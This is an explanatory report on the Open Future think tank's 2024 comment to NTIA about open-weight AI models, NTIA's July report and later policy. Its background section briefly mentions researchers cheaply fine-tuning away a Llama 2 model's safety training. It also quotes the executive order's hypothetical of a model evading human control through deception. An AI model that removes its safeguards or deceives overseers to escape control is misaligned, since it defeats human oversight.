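# Open Future's 2024 comment to the US government on open-weight AI models

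## What NTIA asked, and who Open Future is

In February 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published a request for public comment on how the government should treat powerful AI models that anyone can download. NTIA is the part of the Commerce Department that advises the President on telecommunications and information policy. It collected the responses for a report to the President, which it issued in July. Open Future, a small European think tank, submitted a comment by Paul Keller and Zuzanna Warso.

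### Model weights and what happens when a developer releases them

An AI model turns an input, such as a user's question, into an output. The model's weights are a very long series of numbers that determine the output. Training sets these numbers using an enormous quantity of examples. Anyone who has a copy of the weights, and computers powerful enough to run them, has a working copy of the model.

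Some developers keep a model's weights private and let people use the model only through a website or programming interface. Others post the weights online. By 2024 Meta, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral had all done this for some of their models, though not always their best ones. A model with publicly posted weights is open-weight even if its developer keeps the training data and code private.

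In NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the July report, the agency describes three consequences of a release.

Other people can adapt the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on new material, such as text in a language missing from the original training data. This takes much less money, skill and computing power than building a model from scratch. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards. NTIA cites researchers who stripped the safety training out of one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200 while keeping its performance. The agency concedes that users can also get around the safeguards in closed models, but it judged that open-weight models have significantly fewer safeguards overall.

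The developer also can no longer control or see how people use the model. A model-hosting site such as Hugging Face can take a file down, but anyone who has already downloaded it can pass it on. Mistral released its model Mixtral 8x7b over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party can stop the sharing.

Users can also run the model on their own machines or rented ones, so a hospital or a bank can use it without sending confidential records to the developer. For the same reason, the developer cannot watch for misuse as the operator of a closed model can.

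So each consequence has a good and a bad side that are hard to separate. A rule that kept weights off the internet would take privacy away from the hospital as well as the fraudster. Much of the argument over such rules is about marginal risk, which NTIA defines as the additional risk that widely available weights bring compared with closed models or other technology. If a closed chatbot or a search engine would give an attacker the same help, the marginal risk is zero, even if the help is alarming.

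### The executive order behind the consultation

NTIA took up the subject because of Executive Order 14110, on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence", which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Section 4.6 required the Commerce Department, acting through NTIA and with input from the State Department, to consult companies, academics, civil society and others about the risks and benefits of "dual-use foundation models for which the model weights are widely available", and about suitable policy for them. It also required a report to the President with recommendations. NTIA could propose restrictions in the report, but the report would not impose any.

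The order's term needs unpacking, since it fixes what the consultation was about. A dual-use foundation model must meet all of these conditions:

- It has learned from broad data, generally by self-supervision, a method in which the model learns from the data itself without human labels.
- It contains at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that training sets.
- It applies across a wide range of contexts.
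- It performs very well, or someone could easily modify it to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health and safety.

The order gives three examples of such tasks. A model might substantially lower the barrier for non-experts who want chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws. Or it might evade human control through deception. Technical safeguards do not exempt a model from the definition, which makes sense for open weights in particular because users can easily remove them.

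This definition's size threshold excludes many capable open-weight models because they have fewer than 10 billion parameters. NTIA later acknowledged this limitation and added that smaller new models can match larger old ones. NTIA also shortened the order's phrase to "open foundation models", but many people in the field use "foundation model" for any broadly trained model, regardless of its size or whether it has dangerous capabilities. A commenter who defended open foundation models in general may therefore have been defending a much larger group than the one the President had asked about. NTIA had allowed for this, since it also invited discussion of models outside the order's scope.

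### The request for comment

The request appeared in the Federal Register (2024), the US government's official journal, on 26 February 2024 and gave commenters thirty days, until 27 March, to respond. Business groups asked for at least sixty more days in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Multi-Association NTIA Comment Extension Request* (2024), dated 14 March, but the comment period still closed on 27 March. The request and the responses are in a public file, docket NTIA-2023-0009.

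NTIA's *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* opened with several pages of the agency's own views. The benefits it listed were help for small businesses and universities, more scrutiny by outside experts, competition in markets that depend on AI, and tools for people who resist authoritarian regimes. Commenters who wrote in March that open weights help small firms compete with large ones were therefore repeating a point NTIA had already made. NTIA also warned that concentrating access to foundation models in a few organisations could hold back innovation. The risks it listed were deliberate misuse, weak oversight, unclear accountability, fake intimate images and mass disinformation.

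Nine numbered questions followed. Aaronson (2025) counted 52, including sub-questions, in *Talking to a Brick Wall*, a study of the consultation written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank.

| No. | Subject | One thing NTIA wanted to know |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The meaning of "open" and "widely available" | Whether weights count as widely available once a set number of parties, say 10,000, have them |
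| 2 | Risks, compared with those of non-public weights | Whether governments or others could use released weights to threaten security in new ways |
| 3 | Benefits, compared with those of fully closed models | What open weights offer competition and research |
| 4 | Other components of a model | Which of them, if released together with the weights, would change the risks or benefits |
| 5 | Safety and technical issues | Whether anyone can regain control of weights after release, and at what cost |
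| 6 | Law and business | What the history of open-source software and open data can teach |
| 7 | Governance, voluntary or compulsory, at home and abroad | Which kinds of entities should lead |
| 8 | Planning while the technology changes | Whether the computing power used to build a model is a threshold that will last |
| 9 | Anything else | Which further issues or technologies deserve attention |

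NTIA asked about more than weapons and cyberattacks. An organisation that works on data, licences or the history of open projects could say plenty in answer to questions 3, 4 and 6. In question 7, NTIA also asked which insights from other countries, or from "other societal systems", would be most useful. Commenters could answer as few questions as they liked, and NTIA asked them to give the number of each question they answered. Aaronson found that most concentrated on one or two.

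In the background pages of its request, NTIA noted that "openness" and "wide availability" had no clear or agreed definition, and continued: "There are gradients of 'openness,' ranging from fully 'closed' to fully 'open.'" On this view, a model is more or less open depending on which components its developer releases and on what terms. NTIA took the idea from earlier work, including Irene Solaiman's February 2023 paper, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*. Its presence in the request limits how much credit any commenter can claim for it. In its own comment, New America's Open Technology Institute (2024), a Washington policy group, commended NTIA for "forthrightly acknowledging this gradient".

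In a speech on 21 March 2024, six days before the deadline, Alan Davidson, then head of NTIA, said the agency was encouraged to hear that the choice was not simply between open and closed, and spoke of a "gradient of openness". Aaronson treats the speech as a sign that NTIA was listening to its respondents. The mention of a gradient is weak evidence of this, because NTIA had published the same idea a month earlier, so respondents cannot have introduced the agency to it. Commenters could still add detail. NTIA had written that it needed more information on how licences and methods of distribution fit into an understanding of openness, so a specific proposal on those points would have been useful.

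NTIA (2024) announced on 5 April that it had received 332 written comments, and repeated the figure in its July report. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, put the total at 362 in its survey of the submissions, *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC*, but this may be a mistake. Aaronson counted 326 after removing duplicates.

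Individuals, about a third of whom stayed anonymous, sent 241 of those 326 comments. Firms sent 30, think tanks and research groups 25, non-profits and charities 17, and trade associations nine. Open Future would belong among the think tanks or the non-profits, so it was competing for attention with about forty similar organisations, as well as with Google, Meta and Microsoft. Aaronson noted only four individuals from outside the United States.

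### Open Future

Open Future is a Dutch foundation (*stichting*). Keller started it in 2020 with the sociologist Alek Tarkowski, and the two make up its executive board, according to Open Future's *Transparency* page. In *About me*, Tarkowski calls it "a think tank for the open movement". The open movement is a loose group of organisations that promote free access to knowledge, culture and software. It includes Creative Commons, known for its copyright licences, and Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia.

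Open Future is small and works remotely. Its *annual report 2024* (2025) shows that it had three co-directors and two other staff that year and spent about €573,000. Its *People* page lists current team members working from Amsterdam, Delft, Haarlem, Valladolid and Warsaw.

Open Future's largest funder in 2024 was Arcadia, a charitable foundation, which covered 44% of its expenses. Open Future also received €45,000 that year from AI developers, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, some of which had filed their own comments with NTIA. This funding is only a minor reason to suspect bias in Open Future's comment. It was about 8% of the year's income and went towards workshops on how copyright holders can keep their works out of AI training. The workshops began in April, after NTIA's deadline.

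Open Future set itself three objectives for 2024. It wanted online public spaces that run on a different logic from the commercial internet. It also wanted more digital commons, which are resources that a community or institution shares and governs under agreed rules, and which Open Future presents as an alternative to ordinary private ownership. Third, under the heading "Paradox of Open", it was trying to update the open movement's theory of action so that openness would bring society the greatest benefit. This last aim is a little unusual for an organisation of open advocates, since it treats openness as a means whose results depend on how people design and govern the systems around it.

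Much of this work concerned AI. In the first half of 2024, Open Future and Creative Commons held an online assembly in which 260 experts and activists from 40 countries discussed principles for regulating generative AI, which produces text, images and other material. Open Future also studied how to make more books available for training language models while respecting rights, and in May it published a brief with several partners on the democratic governance of AI systems and datasets. Much of its lobbying was about the copyright provisions of the EU's AI Act and the summary of training data that the Act requires from developers of general-purpose models. Open Future had more expertise in copyright, data and institutions than in weapons or cybersecurity.

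Paul Keller and Zuzanna Warso wrote the comment. Keller, Open Future's Director of Policy, is a political scientist by training. He founded Creative Commons Netherlands in 2005 and sat on the board of Creative Commons from 2013 to 2018, according to his Open Future biography, *Paul Keller*. Between 2015 and 2019 he directed advocacy on the EU's copyright directive for COMMUNIA, an association that defends the public domain, and for Europeana, a digital platform for European cultural heritage. Warso, whose background is in human rights law, has a doctorate in international law and spent more than eight years at the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights in Poland, according to her Open Future page, *Zuzanna Warso*. Since 2019 she has advised the European Commission on the ethics of research projects. She was already research director in June 2024, when the technology conference Berlin Buzzwords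 (2024) introduced her under that title for a keynote on whether digital commons offer a way out of the paradox of open.

Open Future, a European foundation, gives only a general reason for writing to a US agency. It focuses on European policymaking but "selectively engaged" in debates beyond the EU because some of the debates that affect European policy are global. Open Future does not name the NTIA consultation as one of them in its annual report, though it says the report's list of activities is incomplete.

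## What the submission argues about openness and public-interest governance

Searches did not turn up the text of Keller and Warso's comment, so the positions below come from Open Future's other publications and should not be attributed to the comment.

The nearest evidence of what the submission argues is what Keller and Warso, its two authors, wrote in the months before NTIA's deadline. In a November 2023 post on Open Future's blog, Keller and co-authors opposed letting AI companies regulate themselves and called for mandatory transparency and documentation of foundation models. Warso argued the same month that democratising AI development depends on public investment in infrastructure. In December, Keller criticised the compromise on the EU's AI Act because its limited exemption for open-source models would let them be less transparent and less well documented than proprietary ones.

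Open Future's *Policies for the Digital Commons*, published in January 2024, raises a similar concern. It calls openness the strongest counterbalance to the corporate enclosure of information and culture, meaning the conversion of shared resources into private ones. But it also says companies can exploit openness, for example by training commercial AI models on scraped public material such as Wikipedia.

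These views are most relevant to NTIA's question 4, about components other than weights, and question 7, about governance. A comment consistent with them would probably have supported open weights with conditions, though this is a guess.

### A scale or a single definition

People need the training data to see what a model learned from, because the weights alone do not show it. They need both the data and the code to repeat the training. Documentation describes how the developer built and tested the model, and the licence sets out what people may do with it.

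Meta released the weights of Llama 2 but not the training data. Its terms also differed between users, with NTIA citing a report that Meta would charge the largest cloud companies. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released both its GPT-Neo models and The Pile, the dataset used to train them. Researchers studying how language models memorise text wrote that their work would have been impossible without access to both the models and the data.

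A scale captures that difference well, but the Open Source Initiative wanted one recognised definition of open-source AI. In its comment, *OSI's responds to NTIA on widely available AI models* (2024), it credited much of open-source software's success to having such a definition. Its draft definition required that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose, with access to the form best suited to modifying it. OSI conceded that nobody had settled whether weights, training data or both are the equivalent of source code.

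The case for a definition is strongest where the label has consequences, as in a law that exempts open-source models and so has to specify which models qualify. The AI Now Institute, a US research organisation, wants any AI called open source to meet the Open Source Initiative's full definition, to guard against "openwashing", or claiming a release is more open than it is.

The right threshold depends on the purpose of the rule. If the aim is to prevent misuse, the weights matter most, because a restrictive licence can stop a model from counting as open source without making it harder to download. If the aim is to reward transparency, data and documentation matter more, and Keller thought the EU had gone wrong on this point. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) instead proposes tiers of release based on a risk assessment. A scale of openness can help legislators see which components to write into a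 rule, but they still have to choose the threshold.

### What a commons would govern

Open Future developed its alternative more fully in its 2025 *Submission to the public consultation on the European Data Union Strategy*. It proposed a European data commons, a collectively managed pool of data. Archives, broadcasters, research institutions and other custodians would contribute collections, and bodies called Data Labs would handle quality and access. Citizens would help govern the datasets. Data would generally be shared as much as possible, with restrictions where privacy, creators' rights or similar interests require them. Some data would be open to everyone, and some would be available only through gated access.

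This is quite different from posting weights online, after which no institution has to decide anything. The difference also shows the main difficulty with treating open-weight models as a commons, which is that a commons needs enforceable rules. Released weights cannot be recalled, as the Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* also notes.

An essay published by OpenUK, a British open-technology organisation, makes a seemingly opposite complaint, warning that a company can withdraw an open-weight model at any time because weights have no equivalent of the GPL, the software licence that keeps code open when others build on it. Both objections have merit. The company cannot retrieve existing copies, but it can stop releasing new versions, and without the data and training code the community may be unable to make its own. People trying to govern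 open-weight models as a commons therefore have little power over either the users or the company that supplies the models.

Gated access at least partly answers the objection for data, because a custodian can refuse an applicant or set conditions, though it cannot easily undo copies already made or models already trained on the data. It does not answer the objection for weights, because a model is no longer open-weight if its developer controls access by keeping the weights on its own servers. Open Future would face the same problem with Europe's public models, which it wants to be open source.

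Public infrastructure would solve a different part of the problem. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) argues that open models still need computing power, further training, deployment and oversight, which only a few actors can currently provide. Publicly funded institutions could supply these. Warso made a similar point in 2023. These institutions could also keep producing models if a company stopped, and set enforceable terms for the services they host, but they could not control someone running a downloaded copy elsewhere.

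## What NTIA's report took up, and how to tell

NTIA published its report on 30 July 2024, four months after the comment period closed. It advised the government not to restrict open weights for now, but to build the ability to do so if the evidence changed. NTIA does not mention Open Future in the report, but it left most commenters unnamed, so the omission does not show whether the comment had any effect.

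### What NTIA decided

NTIA weighed three approaches. The government could restrict the release of weights, for example with bans, export controls or licences. It could monitor open and closed models and build the capacity to respond to new risks. Or it could accept open release, and perhaps promote it with subsidies and purchasing rules.

Each option had drawbacks. Restrictions would slow safety research, might drive investment and talent abroad, and would not remove the risks if other countries let their developers release similar weights. Promotion would leave the government less able to understand or reduce the risks. Monitoring would need a lot of public money and would burden companies, especially small ones. NTIA chose monitoring, finding that the evidence did not justify imposing restrictions now or ruling them out permanently.

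This favoured openness in practice, though it sounds evenly balanced. Developers were already free to release weights, and NTIA proposed nothing that would stop them.

The monitoring would run in a cycle. The government would first collect evidence by supporting research and by encouraging or, where appropriate, compelling audits and disclosures. It would also keep a list of specific risks, each with indicators to track and thresholds that should trigger a response. Then it would evaluate the evidence against those thresholds. If the marginal risks substantially outweighed the benefits, it would restrict access to models or take other measures, such as controlling dangerous materials.

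In an appendix, NTIA gave a worked example of a model that helps someone make a weapon. The response depends on how much training the person needs and how easily they can get the materials. If they need a doctorate and a heavily regulated supplier, the sample answer is to do nothing. If a master's degree is enough and a specialist supplier will sell the materials without legal restrictions, the agency in charge should consider restricting either that class of models or the materials.

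NTIA offered this only as an illustration and did not recommend any thresholds, which postponed the decision about how much risk is too much. It also conceded that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively.

### When a risk counts as marginal

NTIA's finding depends heavily on what it counted as a marginal risk or benefit. It set three conditions:

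- The risk or benefit differs in size between dual-use foundation models with open weights and those with closed weights.
- It is greater than the risk or benefit from other technologies, such as search engines, and from AI models outside the executive order's definition, such as those with fewer than 10 billion parameters.
- It comes from future open-weight models, over and above those that developers have already released. NTIA applied this mainly to policies that would restrict release, since no such policy can recall weights that are already out.

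Few of the risks NTIA examined clearly met these conditions. NTIA judged that no current model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than information already on the internet. It called the marginal risk of cyberattacks unclear and said assessments of disinformation were mixed.

The clearest harm was sexual imagery of children and of adults who had not consented to it. NTIA concluded that open models had increased this risk beyond that of closed models and existing technology. But the models that produce such imagery are small. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that NTIA used as an example, has 860 million parameters, far below the executive order's threshold. Under NTIA's second condition, the best-documented harm therefore did not count as a marginal risk. NTIA acknowledged that it was extrapolating from models outside the definition,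 but it did not resolve the inconsistency. It sensibly concluded that restrictions aimed only at very large models would miss this harm.

Most research tests models that developers have already released, so it provides little evidence on the condition about future models. NTIA admitted that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might arrive only after the weights were public.

NTIA proposed watching the best closed models, because open models tend to match them later. It called the delay the "policymaking runway". Commenters disagreed about its length. Unlearn.AI, a company, put the gap behind OpenAI's models at six months to a year, and the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, estimated about a year and a half. Meta said no general estimate was possible. Six months would be very little time to test a closed model, agree that it was dangerous and put a restriction in place.

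### How to check a comment for influence

NTIA wrote that its findings rested in large part on public feedback, which included two public events as well as the written comments. Some commenters therefore probably influenced the report. To find out whether a particular one did, it helps to ask four questions:

- Did NTIA cite the commenter by name?
- Does NTIA's wording match the comment's?
- Did few other commenters make the same point?
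- Was the point missing from NTIA's original request?

A comment sent in March cannot have given NTIA an idea that NTIA had already published in February. If many commenters made the same point, none of them can take sole credit for its appearance in the report, though each may have helped persuade NTIA.

The 2024 comment from Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, is a well-documented example of NTIA taking up a comment's ideas. It defined marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase risk relative to closed models or "preexisting technologies like search engines". NTIA quoted this definition in its notes, naming Rishi Bommasani and his co-authors, and adopted a very similar one that also used search engines as an example.

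NTIA clearly used the Stanford comment, but it may have reached much the same definition without it. In the same note, NTIA quoted sixteen other comments that discussed marginal risk or made similar comparisons, and cited a paper by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues that set out a framework for assessing that risk. NTIA had also already asked, in its request, how the risks of open weights compared with those of closed models and of other software and information resources.

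NTIA's report does not cite Open Future's comment. Neither the body of the report nor its 286 notes mention Open Future, Paul Keller or Zuzanna Warso. The only Keller in the notes is M. Keller, who co-wrote a 2019 New York Times article about online images of child sexual abuse.

The lack of a citation is only weak evidence that NTIA ignored Open Future's comment. NTIA received 332 comments and cited about fifty commenters by name, so most comments went uncited even if someone at the agency read them carefully.

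An organisation's views could also have reached the report through a joint letter. NTIA cited one such letter, *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024), three times. The Center for Democracy & Technology, Mozilla and 21 other organisations sent it to the Commerce Secretary two days before the deadline. The signatories asked for policy based on marginal risk and warned against broad export controls on weights. Creative Commons, Open Future's partner in other work that year, signed the letter, but Open Future did not.

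Without the text of Open Future's comment, nobody can compare its wording with that of NTIA's report. The other checks still work for ideas that Open Future or the comment's two authors had published elsewhere, and for the gradient of openness, which was central to the consultation.

### The spectrum of openness

In its report, NTIA again describes openness as a spectrum and adds that access can vary between people and over time. Developers can give vetted researchers access before the public, or release a model in stages so that problems have time to appear.

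NTIA supported this view with quotations from eight commenters who had little else in common. They included Google, Intel, the lawyer Michael Weinberg, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. SIIA, a trade association for information businesses, wrote in its *Response to NTIA's Request for Comment* (2024) that openness is a gradient and that weights are only one of the system components developers can share.

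New America's Open Technology Institute was the most emphatic of the eight. It wrote that there was "no easy binary" between open and closed models, and that treating them as a binary distorted reality. It also wrote that experts had "repeatedly explained" this, so it was not claiming the idea as its own. According to the Open Source Initiative's survey, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group that NTIA did not quote on this point, also wrote of a gradient of openness.

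NTIA's citations show that it took the idea of a spectrum of openness from earlier literature. In its note on the spectrum, NTIA cites Irene Solaiman's 2023 paper and a 2023 policy brief by Bommasani and colleagues, both of which it had already cited in its February request. When NTIA uses the phrase "gradient of openness" later in the report, it credits Solaiman's paper again, along with the comment from her employer, Hugging Face.

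If Open Future argued for a gradient of openness, its overlap with NTIA's report shows agreement but not influence. The same is true of the other commenters who supported the basic idea. Some of them may have contributed detail, but NTIA mostly cited academic papers for staged release, restricted access and licences.

### Openness beyond weights

NTIA also concluded that releasing weights may not be enough to bring large and lasting benefits. The gains for competition and research may also depend on access to the training data, the model's architecture, computing power, skilled staff and funding. On accountability, NTIA wrote that outside testers need access to weights for most useful tests, but that weights alone do not allow the most thorough ones.

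Commenters had more room to influence NTIA on data and code. In February NTIA had listed both as components of a model and asked whether releasing them would change the risks and benefits, but had not answered the question. By July it had a tentative answer, and it credited several commenters. Intel had argued that almost all AI innovation so far came from openly available infrastructure, including transparency about architecture and datasets. Engine, which represents start-ups, had written that documentation and licence terms affect how useful an open model is. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group, a group of academics and other experts, had said that the benefits would be greatest if developers also released training data.

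Open Future would have agreed with all this. Keller had objected to the EU's plan to let open-source models be less transparent than proprietary ones. But so many commenters made the point that NTIA would very likely have included it without Open Future's comment.

NTIA's recommendations are the part of its report closest to Keller's published views. In November 2023 he and his co-authors called for mandatory transparency for foundation models, and NTIA recommended requiring audits and transparency where appropriate. But NTIA traced its support for independent audits to its own March 2024 report on AI accountability, which had a separate history, so the resemblance is probably a coincidence.

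### Market power

NTIA changed its emphasis most on market power. In the request, it warned that a few organisations might control access to foundation models, and suggested that open models could lessen the problem. By July it was also warning that open weights might only make the market look more competitive than it is. Many companies could build products on open models while a few still controlled most of the computing power and expertise.

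NTIA added that a company might release a model to make its own technology the standard, get free development work from outsiders and sell licences later. Such a company need not give anything back to the communities that helped it. NTIA balanced this with benefits, including lower costs for start-ups and the freedom to switch suppliers.

NTIA cited Mozilla's comment for the warning about communities. Mozilla said that openness alone would not create a competitive market and that large companies could co-opt it. Mozilla was drawing on *Open (For Business)*, a 2023 paper by David Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, which NTIA also quoted directly. NTIA also cited a joint comment from the American Civil Liberties Union and two other groups, who feared that large developers would abandon openness once they had gained enough from it.

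This is the best evidence that comments changed how the report treated any idea Open Future cared about. The warning was largely missing from the request, and NTIA credited specific commenters for it. The paper was already public, so NTIA could have found it on its own, but Mozilla's comment at least put it in front of the agency.

In January 2024, Open Future warned about companies exploiting openness by taking shared material to train commercial models, whereas NTIA was concerned that companies gain power by giving models away. Both concerns include the complaint that companies profit from a community without reinvesting in it. A comment from Open Future along these lines could have reinforced Mozilla's, but NTIA gave no sign that it did.

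### Public computing and the commons

NTIA illustrated the gap between companies and universities with the proposed National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power, data and software for researchers. In January 2023, its planners requested $2.6 billion over six years. NTIA estimated that Meta would spend more than $7 billion in 2024 just on graphics processors, the chips that train most large models. Meta expected to have 350,000 of the most advanced ones by the end of the year, while leading universities had hundreds.

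NTIA called the research resource a promising way to subsidise open models, because the plan for it included open-source and open-science principles. Warso also argued for public investment in AI infrastructure, but in November 2023, ten months after the planners published their report. Public Knowledge, a Washington advocacy group, made the case for public computing in its comment, which NTIA quoted. The overlap between Warso and NTIA here is therefore agreement with a plan the US government already had.

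NTIA came closest to taking up commons governance when it wrote that academic researchers use open resources to build "a collective, public body of knowledge". It cited the AI Policy and Governance Working Group, which had called openly shared data, code and infrastructure a foundation of science but allowed for controls on access where safety or security required them.

That describes how researchers share their work, which resembles a commons in some ways. But NTIA did not propose that any community jointly own a model or dataset or set the rules for its use, and it did not discuss custodians like those in Open Future's later plan for European data. If Open Future raised commons governance in its comment, NTIA did not take it up. This would have been the easiest of Open Future's ideas to trace, because it was the least familiar in the American debate.

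### What became of the report

In September 2024, TechFreedom (2024), a technology policy think tank, quoted the main finding of NTIA's report in a comment to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), another Commerce Department agency. NIST was drafting guidance on how developers should manage misuse of their models, and TechFreedom pointed it to NTIA's framework for comparing marginal risks and benefits.

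On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the legal basis for NTIA's report. This left the report as advice to a former president. It also ended the order's requirement that developers of certain powerful models give the government the results of safety tests. NTIA had counted that requirement as a step towards better evidence.

Federal policy then moved closer to promoting openness, an approach NTIA had considered and rejected. In July 2025, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* encouraged open-source and open-weight models and asked NTIA to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt them. It also supported wider access to computing through the National AI Research Resource. The plan kept some monitoring by calling for government evaluations of the national security risks of leading models.

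In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that rivalled leading American ones at reasoning. The main worry about open weights in Congress then partly shifted to Americans using Chinese models. In February, two House members, one from each party, introduced a bill to ban DeepSeek's chatbot from federal government devices.

In 2024 NTIA mostly worried that China and other rivals would build on American weights. It also hoped that American open models would win users abroad and leave less room for those rivals' models. But it warned that American restrictions on release would achieve little if other countries did not adopt similar ones. A ban on use avoids that problem because it does not depend on stopping a Chinese company from publishing its weights.
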